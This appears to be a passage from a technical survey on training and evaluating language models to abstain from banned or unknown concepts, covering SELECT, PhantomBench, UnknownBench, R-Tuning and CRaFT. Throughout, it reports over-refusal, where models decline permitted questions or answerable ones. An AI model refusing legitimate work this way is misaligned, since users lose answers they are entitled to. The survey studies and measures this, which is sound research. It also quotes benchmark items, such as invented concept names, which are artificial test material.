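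GPT-5 answered 99% of the permitted questions and refused 98% of the forbidden ones. The rates were 99.8% and 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, and 95% and 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These three models score 95 to 97 points when the two rates are added and 100 is subtracted, as for *J*. Llama 3.1 8B, the only one of the models that also appears in SELECT, answered nearly all the permitted questions but refused only 25% of the forbidden ones, for a score of 25. In SELECT it had refused 97% of questions about the banned concept, so it can follow a ban on one named concept much better than a ban on everything outside its job.

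These scores show that the large models of 2025 can obey a prompt that sets a broad boundary, but not that they have solved SELECT. An exam question about physics has almost nothing in common with a medical appointment, so a model can reject it without drawing a fine distinction. In SELECT, the questions that caused over-refusal were about concepts closely related to the target. No one has tested whether the newer models also answer questions about oceans when told to avoid rivers, though GPT-4o's 95% specificity in 2024 suggests that they would do reasonably well.

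Lei and colleagues also tried steering on three small models, each in two roles. In five of the six cases, steering increased refusals of forbidden questions, while answers to permitted questions stayed the same or fell by at most six points. The largest gain was for Ministral 8B in the banking role, where refusals rose from 70% to 98%. In the sixth case, with Ministral 8B as a medical scheduler, refusals rose from 86% to 100% but answers to permitted questions fell from 77% to 65%. These figures are for the best layer and steering strength that a search found for each case, so an operator who used one fixed setting should expect worse results.

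### Distance from the target and depth in the tree

Generalisation is an average over all of a concept's descendants, whether close or distant. The Nile, for example, is one step below rivers and several steps below places, but a ban on places should still cover it. Vasisht and colleagues plotted the refusal rate for Llama 3.1 8B against the number of steps. Between one step and five, refusals fell by 20% to 60% with prompting and steering, but held steady or rose with fine-tuning.

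One plausible explanation is that a model following a prompt has to identify the Nile as a place before it can apply the ban, and nothing in a question about Egyptian dams suggests the word "place". Fine-tuning may avoid the problem because its examples include questions about concepts below the target. A broad concept has many more remote descendants than close ones, so a random sample of those questions would mostly cover the remote ones.

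However, distance is hard to separate from breadth. The tree is only six levels deep, so a descendant five steps away must belong to one of the broadest concepts, such as places or people. A low refusal rate at that distance could be partly due to models struggling with very broad bans. This appears to explain only a small part of the low rate, since abstention rates rise by only 7% on average from the first level of the tree to the fifth.

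Narrow targets have the opposite problem. As the target moves down the tree, the model refuses more of the questions it should, including those about descendants, but specificity falls. There are good reasons to expect this, though Vasisht and colleagues call it somewhat surprising. The Nile's siblings are other rivers, which are harder to tell apart from it than people or products are from places. A question about flooding on the Thames may differ from one about flooding on the Nile by a single word. A narrow target also has more ancestors, and it can be hard to answer questions about them without mentioning the target. For example, an answer about the world's longest rivers would probably include the Nile.

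This affects the specificity figures in both tables, because nearly three quarters of SELECT's concepts are at the bottom of the tree. Specificity is therefore measured mostly on narrow bans, and generalisation only on broader ones. Computing both scores on the broader concepts alone would probably give a higher *J* for every technique.

Specificity falls less with depth under fine-tuning than under the other methods. Vasisht and colleagues still recommend steering for narrow bans, because its specificity starts higher, and fine-tuning for bans that must cover everything below the target. That advice fits the results better than their claim that fine-tuning has the best overall trade-off.

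To check whether some concepts are harder to ban than others, they ranked the concepts by score under each technique. The rankings agreed only weakly across techniques, with correlations mostly below 0.5. Agreement was closer between the two prompting methods (0.67) and between the two fine-tuning methods (0.61). Different models under the same technique often agreed even more closely. For example, the abstention rates of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B under few-shot prompting had a correlation of 0.81. The difficulty of a ban therefore seems to depend more on the technique than on the concept or the model.

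In most cases, the scores correlated only weakly with how often a concept appears in Dolma, a large public corpus of training text. The clear exception was fine-tuned Mistral 7B, which showed high correlations. This is a rough check because Dolma only approximates the text these models were trained on.

### Bans on combinations

A model that abstains from questions about dumping plastics in rivers should still discuss plastics, rivers and most other kinds of pollution. Every technique did worst on combined concepts like this one. The models still refused most questions about the target, with abstention rates only 3.4% lower on average than for single concepts, but they also refused many more of the questions they should have answered.

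On the four open models, SFT's average specificity falls from 69.2% for single concepts to 47.7% for combinations, so the fine-tuned models refuse more than half of the related questions that the ban on a combination does not cover. Steering's specificity falls by a similar amount, from 86.4% to 63.7%. Generalisation rises to 90% for SFT and 73% for steering, as one would expect from models that have become more likely to refuse any question in the area.

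Steering and SFT swap places when judged by the gap between the two scores. Steering now has the smallest gap, at 10 points, and SFT has one of the largest, at 43. Vasisht and colleagues therefore name steering as the best trade-off for combinations and SFT as the worst. But *J* falls to about 37 points for steering and 38 for SFT, so the two are as close on that measure as they were before. Both techniques made models refuse more often. This narrowed the gap for steered models, which had been answering too much, and widened it for SFT models.

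Related concepts share more with the target when the target is a combination than when it is a single concept. A question about dumping chemicals in rivers, one level up the tree, has the same verb and location as the target, so a model that reacts to either part of the banned combination will refuse it. Some combinations, such as drinking liquor in universities, are also less innocuous, and earlier safety training could be causing additional refusals.

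Few-shot prompting on GPT-4o again has the highest *J*, at 53 points, down from 74. Newer models also struggle with combined rules of a different kind. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested requests that fall under two or more of a company's policies at once. In one example, a customer with diabetes asks about lunch options, and the chatbot may describe products but may not give personal medical advice. The right reply gives the product information and withholds the advice. They also reviewed 1,000 real cases from deployed chatbots, and nearly half involved more than one policy.

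Across five models, error rates were 2.4% to 4.2% when each request involved a single policy and 15.9% to 49.3% when the same policies applied together. Length does not explain the difference, because the shortest quarter of the combined requests produced about as many errors as the longest. Some errors were over-refusals, in which the model withheld permitted content, while others disclosed forbidden content. Liu and colleagues chose requests likely to cause trouble, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models err in ordinary traffic. GPT-5.5 had the lowest error rate, but it also wrote the test requests. SELECT has the same problem with GPT-4o.

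### Do the models know that the Nile is a river?

A model that had not learned that the Nile is a river might discuss it despite a ban on rivers. If such gaps in knowledge were the usual reason for poor generalisation, no abstention technique could be expected to fix it.

Vasisht and colleagues tested this by asking each model whether statements of the form "the Nile is an instance, subtype or category of rivers" were true or false, with one statement for each parent-child pair in the tree. Across most models and techniques, only about 35% of wrong answers to questions about descendants involved a relation the model had also got wrong in the true-or-false test. They conclude that lack of knowledge is not the main cause of these errors.

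The conclusion is probably right, but the 35% figure is unreliable. It shows only that the two failures occur together, and the model might have failed to refuse some of those questions even if it had known the relation. A proper estimate also requires the rate of wrong relations among the questions that the model correctly refused. If that rate were also 35%, the missing knowledge would not explain any of the failures to refuse.

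The test could also overestimate what a model knows. Every statement in it was true, so a model inclined to agree with whatever it reads would appear to know the whole tree. The test covered only single steps, too. A model may know that the Nile is a river and that a river is a water body, yet fail to combine the two when asked about the Nile under a ban on water bodies.

A model can also encode a relation without using it. Few-shot prompting, which included written reasoning about the ban, raised generalisation on five of the six models. This is consistent with the models already encoding the relation and needing a prompt to use it, but the prompt also contained two examples about descendants, and specificity fell on most models.

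Similarity may be another part of the explanation. People more readily extend a new fact about birds to robins than to penguins, although they know that both are birds. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) found a similar pattern in language models. The similarity between two nouns correlates strongly with whether a model extends a property from one to the other, and it explains many of the model's mistakes in both directions. If a ban generalizes in the same way, a ban on rivers would cover typical rivers more reliably than unusual ones, and it would also affect lakes that closely resemble rivers. This would account for both kinds of error, but the study concerns properties such as those of birds, so applying it to refusals is a guess, and nobody seems to have tested it on SELECT.

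### English questions, one at a time

All the SELECT scores come from single English questions that GPT-4o wrote. A real user might discuss Egyptian history for ten minutes before the Nile comes up, and that long conversation would push the model towards a helpful answer. Vasisht and colleagues leave such conversations and other languages to future work.

Lei and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B refused 94% of the forbidden exam questions in English, but only 50% in Chinese and 63% in Hindi. The largest Qwen 3 model refused about 99% in all three languages. How well an English score predicts refusal in other languages may therefore depend on the model.

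The method of counting refusals may also favour some techniques. With the zero-shot prompt, Llama 3.1 used the prescribed reply, "Abstained", in 93% of its refusals and Gemma 2 in 82%. A steered model has no prescribed reply and may word its refusals in many ways, so a program that looks for set phrases is more likely to misclassify them. Small differences between prompting and steering could come from the counting method alone.

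## When the concept is unknown to the model

All of SELECT's scores concern concepts that a model knows but must not discuss. The two measures do not carry over unchanged to concepts the model has never learned about. A ban on rivers also covers the Nile, but a model that doesn't know a broad concept may still know a narrower one within it. For example, a model may be able to describe guinea pigs in detail without having learned about *Cavia*, their genus. A model may also know the Nile well but know nothing about the Atbara, one of its tributaries.

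### Ignorance does not follow the tree

Models tend to know less about narrow concepts than about broad ones. *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?* (2024) tests GPT-4 on each link in one branch of a catalogue of languages. GPT-4 got every link right except two near the bottom, one of which was from Hailu to Hakka Chinese. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) reports a similar decline for 18 models that identify organisms in photographs. Their average accuracy was 72.5% for the phylum (a broad group such as the molluscs), 24.7% for the genus and 12.3% for the scientific name. Accuracy is higher for phyla partly because there are far fewer of them to guess from, and a model may also fail because it cannot see the relevant detail.

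One likely cause is that texts often state a fact only in general terms. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) checked 3,444 facts linking drugs to diseases against Wikipedia articles and medical abstracts. The texts named the exact disease for 22.5% of the facts and only a wider family of diseases for another 13.3%. A model trained on such texts could learn the family but not the disease.

The pattern has exceptions in both directions. In a test in *BioSpark* (2025), GPT-3.5 placed the boxer crab among the Hymenoptera, the insect order of bees and wasps. Having the animal's name evidently did not ensure that the model knew its group. Knowledge also varies between branches at the same taxonomic level. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) found that models did 6.5 percentage points better on vertebrates than on other groups and especially badly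 on fungi, which biologists have studied less.

### What the measures should count instead

Suppose *Cavia* is unknown to a model that can answer questions about guinea pigs. Refusing those questions would be over-refusal, but SELECT's generalisation score would reward it because guinea pigs sit below *Cavia* in the tree.

The counts therefore have to depend on which concepts the model knows. Generalisation should be the share of questions about other unknown concepts that the model declines, and specificity the share of questions about nearby known concepts that it answers. The known concepts can lie above, beside or below the unknown one. Youden's *J* is still the difference between two refusal rates, now the rate for unknown concepts minus the rate for known ones.

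The change affects the scores substantially. Imagine a district with ten villages, four known to the model and six unknown, and 30 questions about each. The model declines 150 of the 180 questions about the unknown villages and 30 of the 120 about the known ones. Generalisation is 83%, specificity is 75% and *J* is 58 points. If one unknown village is the target and its nine siblings are scored as in SELECT, specificity falls to 43%, because the model answers only 115 of the 270 questions about the siblings. A model that invented an answer to every one of those questions would have a specificity of 100%.

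Under the new definitions, two models with different knowledge get different lists of questions. The lists also depend on how the tester checks what a model knows. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, models could often pick an organism's common name from four options, but their accuracy averaged 3.9% when they had to supply the name themselves. The multiple-choice test would therefore count more names as known than the open-ended test would.

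### Four kinds of unknown

An invented concept has no correct definition. If a user asks about "urodynamic carotid stenosis", a term made up for *PhantomBench*, the model should reply that it has no information about such a condition, and should not offer a definition. It could add that carotid stenosis is a narrowing of an artery in the neck, and ask where the user saw the phrase.

A question about a rare but real concept, such as the small village, has a true answer that the model can't give. The model should say that it can't answer and describe the village's district if it can, but it would be false to say that the village doesn't exist.

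A concept newer than the training data looks the same to the model as an invented one, since neither appears in that data. Partly for this reason, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) use made-up words in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* to stand in for concepts that do not exist yet. A model that flatly denies that an unfamiliar film festival exists will be wrong if the festival was founded last month rather than invented by a tester. The safer reply is that the model has no record of the festival, which may have started after its training data ends.

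The remaining case is a known concept with an unknown attribute. A model may have learned a painter's works and century but not her birthday, and it should decline only the birthday. The attribute may also be missing from a document the user supplies. *PhantomFill* (2026) describes a social media post that shows 12,400 likes but no replies. When GPT-5.5 was asked about the mood of the replies, 98% of its free-text answers reported that there was no reply data. When the output format required a value for the mood, it invented one in all 40 trials. A developer who wants a model to abstain on single attributes has to allow "unknown" as a value in the output format.

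### A less exact answer in place of a refusal

In several of these cases, the best reply is for the model to decline to give the detail and name the wider category instead. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) argues that a model unsure of a specific answer but confident of a more general one should give the general one, because refusing would withhold useful information.

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, put a number on that usefulness. Their score is 0 for no answer, −1 for a wrong answer and a value between 0 and 1 for a correct one. For a correct date, the value is

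*G* = log(1,000 ÷ *w*) ÷ log(1,000 ÷ *d*)

where *w* is the length in years of the period named and *d* is one day, or 1/365 of a year. The right day earns 1, the right year 0.54 and the right decade 0.36. Suppose a model is sure of the year and has a probability *p* of naming the right day. Naming the day earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so it beats the year only if *p* is above 0.77. Below that, the model does better to stop at the year, which always beats refusing.

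They also trained four models to behave this way. For each of 1,640 prominent people, they asked a model the same question 20 times. If at least 16 replies agreed on a year but not a day, they trained the model to give only the year. If the replies agreed on nothing, they trained it to say "I don't know". Accuracy on dates rose by between 9 and 42 percentage points. Some of that gain is automatic, because a vague answer is harder to get wrong, but the score above also rose for all four models. However, replies can agree and still be wrong, so a model that recalls the same wrong year every time will learn to keep stating it.

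Generalisation and specificity are poorly suited to coarse answers, because they depend only on whether a response is an answer or a refusal. If a user asks who wrote a book, SELECT's program would count both "a Scottish novelist" and "a novelist" as answers, though the second tells the user almost nothing.

A model can also guess more often when it is given the wider category of the answer. Rayeed and colleagues gave three models a page about a drug and asked which disease the drug treats or should not be used for. The models could choose one of five diseases or a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". Some pages named only the disease's family, for instance hyperlipidemia when the answer was familial hyperlipidemia, and others named neither the disease nor its family. Qwen2.5 7B declined to answer 84% of questions when the page named neither, but only 55% when it named the family.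 Its correct answers rose from 14% to 27% of questions, and its wrong answers from 3% to 18%.

Those two sets of pages concerned different facts, so Rayeed and colleagues also compared the result for each question with the result when the model saw no page. In this comparison, naming the family lowered abstention by 13.8 points across the three models, and about half of the extra answers were wrong. They then edited pages that named the exact disease. Replacing the disease name with the family name led to 17.4 points less abstention than deleting the sentence did, which is good evidence that the family name itself causes the guessing. Telling the model to abstain when a page names only a broad category did not stop the guessing, and the effect also appeared in 900 questions about species and their genera.

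The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates the problem, since none of the options allowed an answer like "some form of hyperlipidemia". In a smaller check with free-text replies, no model gave the exact disease when the page named only the family. But guesses often come from this kind of partial knowledge, so an instruction to give the wider category needs to be tested to see whether it encourages guessing.

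### Invented words as a test

Researchers who test models with invented concepts don't have to find out which concepts each model has learned about, because no model can have learned about these. Liu, Wang and colleagues took this approach in 2023 with UnknownBench, since only the developers could search the models' training data for gaps. One of its three tasks has 2,078 questions about non-existent concepts. The team took made-up names for animals, foods, countries, medicines, sports and general nouns, mostly from an online name generator, and inserted them into question templates. Another 2,072 questions use the same templates with real names. For example, a model should name the capital of France but decline to name the capital of the invented country Eprurg.

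Because the questions were matched, the researchers could subtract the refusal rate on answerable questions from the rate on unanswerable ones. This difference is *J*, though they use another name for it. The best model, GPT-4, refused 65.1% of the unanswerable questions and 12.1% of the answerable ones, a difference of 53 percentage points. These figures do not measure the response to unknown concepts alone, because they combine all three tasks, one of which uses questions with false premises, such as why human blood is colourless.

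The real names are reasonable siblings because an invented animal is compared with real animals. But the model may never have learned about a particular real medicine, and declining to describe it would count against the model. Invented names such as "Sruseoc" also look strange, so a model could score well by learning to refuse odd spellings, without getting better at recognising what it does not know.

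### How PhantomBench makes and checks its concepts

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, June 2026) builds its invented concepts from pieces of real names to make them look more familiar. It includes 36,901 technical terms and 25,510 entities such as events, places and creative works, for a total of 62,411.

Invented terms are made by replacing half of the words in a real term with other real words or blends of two. For example, "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry", where "entermolecule" blends "enteric" and "macromolecule". Invented entities combine a phrase that recurs across a category with rarer words, as in "Battle for Wagner", which uses the phrase "Battle for" from historical events.

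They then search for each invented concept in a version of the public text corpus Dolma with more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), trying four capitalization patterns, and discard any concept that appears even once. Two fluent English speakers also rated a sample of the names for plausibility and specificity. They rated invented entities as less specific than rare real ones, at 2.6 against 3.6 on a five-point scale. Their ratings of invented and real terms did not differ significantly, but the sample was small and the raters' agreement on plausibility was barely better than chance.

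The questions cover whether the concept exists, what it means, when it began or happened, and where. Gemini 2.5 Flash labels whether each reply abstains, including its own replies, since it is one of the 21 models tested. On 120 sample replies, its labels agreed with those of four human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. Abstention is defined broadly and includes saying that the concept does not seem to exist, asking for context, and suggesting that the user meant something else. Any other reply counts as a hallucination.

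### Which questions and models produce inventions

Six models answered questions about the whole benchmark. The table gives the percentage of replies that counted as hallucinations.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 | 10.3 |
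| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 16.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 | 33.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 | 73.3 |
| Six-model average | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 | 25.1 |

On average, the models hallucinated about twice as often when asked what a concept means as when asked whether it exists. Gemma 3 12B raises the averages considerably. Without it, the rates are 22.8% for questions about meaning and 10.2% for questions about existence. Gemma 3 12B is newer and larger than Gemma 2 9B, yet its overall hallucination rate is more than four times as high.

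Jung and Gonen suggest that a question such as "Where did it happen?" leads a model to assume that the event is real. This explanation fits most of the table but not Llama 3.1 8B, which wrongly accepted that a concept existed 10% of the time but supplied a date for one only 1.4% of the time. They also point out that a question about meaning has more plausible answers than one about a date or place. Models also hallucinated more on questions about a term's origin, uses and related ideas, which are similarly open, than on questions about dates and places.

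The other 15 models answered questions about smaller selections. Within the Qwen 3 family, hallucination mostly became rarer as the models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then increased at 32 billion. On invented entities, the 14-billion-parameter model hallucinated 10% of the time, averaged over the four kinds of question, and the largest 27%, about the same as the smallest. In the Llama 3 family, the rate was 5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 21% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Two families are too few to separate the effect of size from differences in training, but they show that a larger model does not always hallucinate less. Specialist training gave mixed results. A medical version of Gemma 3 hallucinated about half as often as the original on invented medical terms, while medical and legal versions of Mistral did worse than the models they were based on.

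Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did well when asked whether a concept existed and badly on most other questions. At its low reasoning setting, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B accepted only 4% of invented terms as real but gave a place for 73% of them. At the medium setting, the rate for places fell to 44%, but this improvement is unreliable because the rate counts only completed answers, and the model reached its length limit before answering three quarters of the place questions. It finished 80% of its replies to questions about meaning, where the rate fell from 55% to 41%. Counting every unfinished reply as a hallucination would raise the latter rate to about 53%, so more reasoning seems to have helped a little there.

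None of the models tested is newer than 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the best current systems. Jung and Gonen also note that commercial chatbots now often search the web first and often abstain when the search finds nothing. Search helps less when it returns only a few poor matches for a rare concept, or when privacy rules forbid sending the question to an outside service.

### Invented, rare and common concepts

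Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B have the lowest hallucination rates in the table, but they also tended to abstain more on common real concepts (those with at least 500 appearances in Dolma). Their low rates are therefore partly due to a general tendency to abstain.

Some of those abstentions on common concepts were probably correct. Jung and Gonen sorted the abstaining replies by type and found that, for common concepts, the models often acknowledged that the concept existed but did not give the attribute. A stock question such as "Where was it discovered?" has no sensible answer for many familiar terms. The benchmark's questions therefore sometimes fail to distinguish an unknown concept from a known concept that lacks the attribute, which makes the models look less selective than they are.

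To test whether invented concepts can stand in for rare ones, Jung and Gonen collected real concepts that appear at most 15 times in Dolma. They calculated abstention rates for 64 combinations of eight models, four question types, and two concept types (terms and entities). Across these combinations, the abstention rate on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with the rate on rare concepts and at only 0.322 with the rate on common ones. The models also worded their abstentions similarly for invented and rare concepts.

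Given the correlation of 0.755, a model that often abstains on invented names will probably also abstain often on rare real ones. But the correlation leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained, and it does not show that the two rates are equal or that the model abstains on the right rare concepts. A model may have learned about a village with ten mentions in its training text, and a test with invented villages cannot detect a needless refusal to answer questions about it. Dolma is the training corpus of only one of the eight models, OLMo-7B, so "rare" is an estimate for the others.

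### False claims inside an abstention

An abstention can still contain hallucinations. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 23 (35.9%) made specific claims about related concepts. They checked these claims against the web and found something false in 11 of the 23 replies, or 17.2% of all 64. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 28%.

One question was about the "Delta Air train crash", an invented event. Qwen 3 8B replied that no such event appeared to be well documented, then said that a train derailment near the Atlanta airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. Jung and Gonen marked that as a hallucination too. A judge that only records whether the model abstained would give this reply full credit. An evaluation therefore needs to separately check the related facts that make a refusal helpful, such as what carotid stenosis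 is.

### Does a concept missing from a corpus exist?

The method relies on the invented concepts not existing, but their absence from a corpus does not prove this. Jung and Gonen acknowledge that Dolma may have missed some real concepts. The version they used also stops in 2023, so it cannot rule out concepts named later. If someone founded the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", one of the benchmark's invented concepts, next year, a model with newer training data could describe it correctly and still be marked as hallucinating.

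The problem is greater for new combinations of real words than for blends such as "entermolecule". The list of invented terms includes "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can cause skin reactions, and dermatitis is skin inflammation, so a doctor would understand the phrase even if it were new. A model that gave this sensible reading without a caveat might be marked as hallucinating. Better medical knowledge could therefore raise a model's measured hallucination rate on such terms.

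All the models were tested on the same list, so a few mistaken entries would not explain the gap between Gemma 3's 73% and Llama 3.1's 7%. Small differences between models are less reliable. Jung and Gonen's method can generate new concepts for any field, and checking a random sample through a web search or with a specialist would show how many of them are real or at least meaningful.

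## Training a model to say "I don't know"

Fine-tuning can teach a model to decline questions it cannot answer, but the trainer first has to find such questions. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues introduced R-Tuning, which finds them by testing the model on its own training data. Much of the later work refines this method or tries to fix its faults, but researchers also still use it unchanged. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses it because it is popular, along with a version for models that consult retrieved documents before answering.

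### R-Tuning step by step

To start R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues ask a base model a set of questions, once each, and compare its replies with reference answers. They put the questions it answers correctly in a "certain" set and the rest in an "uncertain" set.

They then rewrite the training examples. In the main version, they keep the correct answer in every example and add the question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?", followed by "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set. In the replacement version, they replace the answers in the uncertain set with a phrase such as "It is not known". In later papers, "refusal-aware instruction tuning" usually refers to the replacement version.

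The last step is ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues make one pass through the rewritten examples and count errors only on the answer and the statement of certainty, so that training does not teach the model to write the questions.

A model trained on the main version still answers every question. To measure its confidence, a program has to append the follow-up question and the words "I am", then read the probability that the next word is "sure". Without that step, a developer gets the answer with no sign of uncertainty.

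The replacement version puts the refusal in the reply itself, but some of its 16 stock phrases imply that nobody can know the answer, when they should express only that the model doesn't know it. For example, one trained model replied that it was impossible to know where Hippolyte Le Bas died, although he is known to have died in Paris.

A third version does without reference answers. Zhang and colleagues ask the model each question ten times and measure how much the replies disagree, using the entropy

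*u* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of replies that give a particular answer. Ten identical replies give *u* = 0, and an even split between two answers gives *u* = 0.69. The half of the questions with the highest *u* get the label "I am unsure", however much or little the model knows.

In eight of twelve tests, models trained this way were better than the main version at ranking their correct answers above their wrong ones. In all twelve, they were also better than ordinarily fine-tuned models whose confidence was estimated from ten answers to each test question. The second result suggests that training works better than a confidence threshold set from repeated answers, at least for these models.

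### How far the refusals carried over

The tests used three early open models, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. One dataset, ParaRel, has short factual questions, such as which country a politician is a citizen of. Zhang and colleagues trained the models on questions from 15 of its subject areas and tested them on new questions from those areas and from 16 others.

For the replacement version, they report how many questions each model answered and how many of those the original model had answered correctly. These figures are enough to calculate generalisation and specificity as redefined for unknown concepts, if a question counts as known when the original model answered it correctly.

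| Model | Subject areas | Generalisation (%) | Specificity (%) | *J* (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | Same as in training | 80 | 88 | 68 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | New | 69 | 63 | 32 |
| LLaMA 7B | Same as in training | 80 | 84 | 65 |
| LLaMA 7B | New | 84 | 51 | 36 |
| LLaMA 13B | Same as in training | 84 | 83 | 67 |
| LLaMA 13B | New | 86 | 60 | 46 |

In new subject areas, the two larger models still declined about 85% of the questions they could not answer correctly. But they also declined 40% to 49% of the questions they could, compared with about 16% in the areas they were trained on. Their ability to decline the right questions therefore transferred only in part.

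The results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, are harder to interpret because a model can guess correctly. OpenLLaMA 3B answered only 2.4% of the questions in new subjects. Its original accuracy was 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, so refusing nearly everything was probably right. LLaMA 13B was originally more accurate, and its *J* was 25 points in familiar subjects and 29 in new ones.

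Zhang and colleagues also trained the models on five datasets at once and tested them on a sixth, HaluEval. R-Tuning scored 1 to 5 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are also its most accurate. They conclude that refusal is a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks, which is a strong conclusion to draw from gains of this size on one unseen dataset.

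R-Tuning's most impressive results are on unanswerable questions. The models refused 87% to 99% of them across three benchmarks, including UnknownBench's set of invented concepts, while ordinarily fine-tuned models refused at most 35%. However, Zhang and colleagues tested only unanswerable questions and left out UnknownBench's matching questions about real concepts, so the results cannot distinguish an ability to recognize unanswerable questions from a general reluctance to answer. The drop in specificity on ParaRel suggests that reluctance explains at least part of the result.

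### Near-identical questions with opposite labels

Zhu and colleagues, who developed an alternative called CRaFT, blame over-refusal on two faults in the labels, one of which they call a static conflict.

Suppose a trainer asks a model ten times which river the Atbara flows into, and the model correctly answers "the Nile" six times. Asked ten times about the Dinder, it correctly answers "the Blue Nile" four times. If the trainer counts a question as known when at least half the answers are right, the training data will pair the Atbara question with "the Nile" and the Dinder question with "I don't know". Yet the two questions differ by one word, and the model knows almost as much about the Dinder as about the Atbara.

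A simplified calculation shows what training then does. Suppose the model cannot tell the two questions apart, so that it refuses both with the same probability *q*. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to minimise a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the desired response. With one answer and one refusal in the data, the part of the loss that depends on *q* is

−log(1 − *q*) − log *q*

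which is lowest at *q* = ½. Zhu and colleagues used four refusals for every ordinary answer in their experiments. With that ratio, the loss becomes −log(1 − *q*) − 4 log *q*, which is lowest at *q* = 4/5. Their tests always took the model's most probable response, so a model in this position would refuse both questions every time, including the one about the Atbara that it usually gets right.

Real models can tell similar questions apart to some extent, so the effect should be weaker in practice. But the calculation suggests that the ratio of refusals to answers matters as much as the labels. In contrast, the data that Vasisht and colleagues used for assigned concepts had more ordinary answers than refusals.

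Zhu and colleagues looked for static conflicts in real data by comparing the activations that different questions produce in the model's last layer. For each question labelled "I don't know", they found the most similar question that kept its answer. They counted the pair as a conflict if the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations exceeded a threshold such as 0.97, where 1 means they point in the same direction. These conflicts were common across the models and datasets they tried.

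Their mathematical explanation is less convincing. They argue that a tiny change in activations can make an answer's correctness jump, while the model's certainty changes smoothly. This holds if correctness means whether the top answer is right, since that can flip when two candidates are nearly tied. But on multiple-choice questions they measure correctness by the probability of the right option, which also changes smoothly.

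### Knowledge that changes during training

The other fault, a dynamic conflict, arises because fine-tuning changes what a model can recall. After some training, the model in the example might name the right river for the Dinder eight times out of ten. The training label for that question would still be "I don't know", so further training would push the model to refuse even though it can now answer.

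Zhu and colleagues looked for such changes by briefly fine-tuning a model on the questions it already answered most correctly and confidently, which they call rehearsal training, and then testing it again. On MMLU, 69% of the questions on which Llama 3 8B had scored below 0.5 improved. This counts any rise in the probability of the right option, so the model may still not know the answers to some of these questions. On TriviaQA, which has open-ended trivia questions, only 12% to 23% improved, depending on the amount of rehearsal. Dynamic conflicts therefore seem to matter less for questions that require the model to supply a name or date itself.

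### What CRaFT changes

CRaFT leaves the conflicting examples out of the training data. It measures the model's correctness and certainty on every question before rehearsal, and its correctness again afterwards. For open-ended questions, certainty is the average similarity between ten replies. It then drops any unknown question on which the model improved during rehearsal. From the rest, it keeps the known questions with the most certain replies, with their answers, and the unknown questions with the least certain replies, labeled "I don't know".

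The question about the Atbara would probably be left out, since the model tends to answer it correctly but with low certainty. The one about the Dinder would also be left out if the model improved on it during rehearsal. If not, the model's uncertain replies would favour keeping it, with the label "I don't know". Either way, the two questions would no longer conflict. Questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer every time would probably be left out too, because its certainty is high. CRaFT therefore has few examples for teaching a model to refuse when it is confidently wrong.

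The table gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers for Llama 3 8B. The model refused most of the remaining questions. Zhu and colleagues trained on MMLU and tested on ARC-Challenge, a science exam. They also trained on TriviaQA and tested on Natural Questions, which come from real web searches.

| Method | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 / 33.1 | 80.6 / 19.5 | 66.8 / 33.2 | 40.3 / 59.7 |
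| Instruction to admit ignorance | 50.0 / 17.0 | 65.3 / 14.4 | 53.9 / 20.8 | 31.1 / 38.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.5 / 30.5 | 80.3 / 19.7 | 55.0 / 38.1 | 21.0 / 48.5 |
| Relabelling by correctness | 63.9 / 21.6 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 17.2 / 25.6 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 | 74.1 / 12.7 | 43.5 / 10.9 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

To summarise such results, Zhu and colleagues propose the truthful helpfulness score. Write *C*<sub>0</sub> and *W*<sub>0</sub> for the original model's shares of correct and wrong answers, and *C* and *W* for the trained model's. The score works out as

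*C* − *W* × (*C*<sub>0</sub> ÷ *W*<sub>0</sub>) = *C*<sub>0</sub> × (*C* ÷ *C*<sub>0</sub> − *W* ÷ *W*<sub>0</sub>)

The bracket on the right is the share of correct answers the model still gives after training minus the share of wrong answers it still gives. If training only replaces answers with refusals, this difference is Youden's *J*. A model that refuses at random keeps the same share of correct and wrong answers, so it scores zero.

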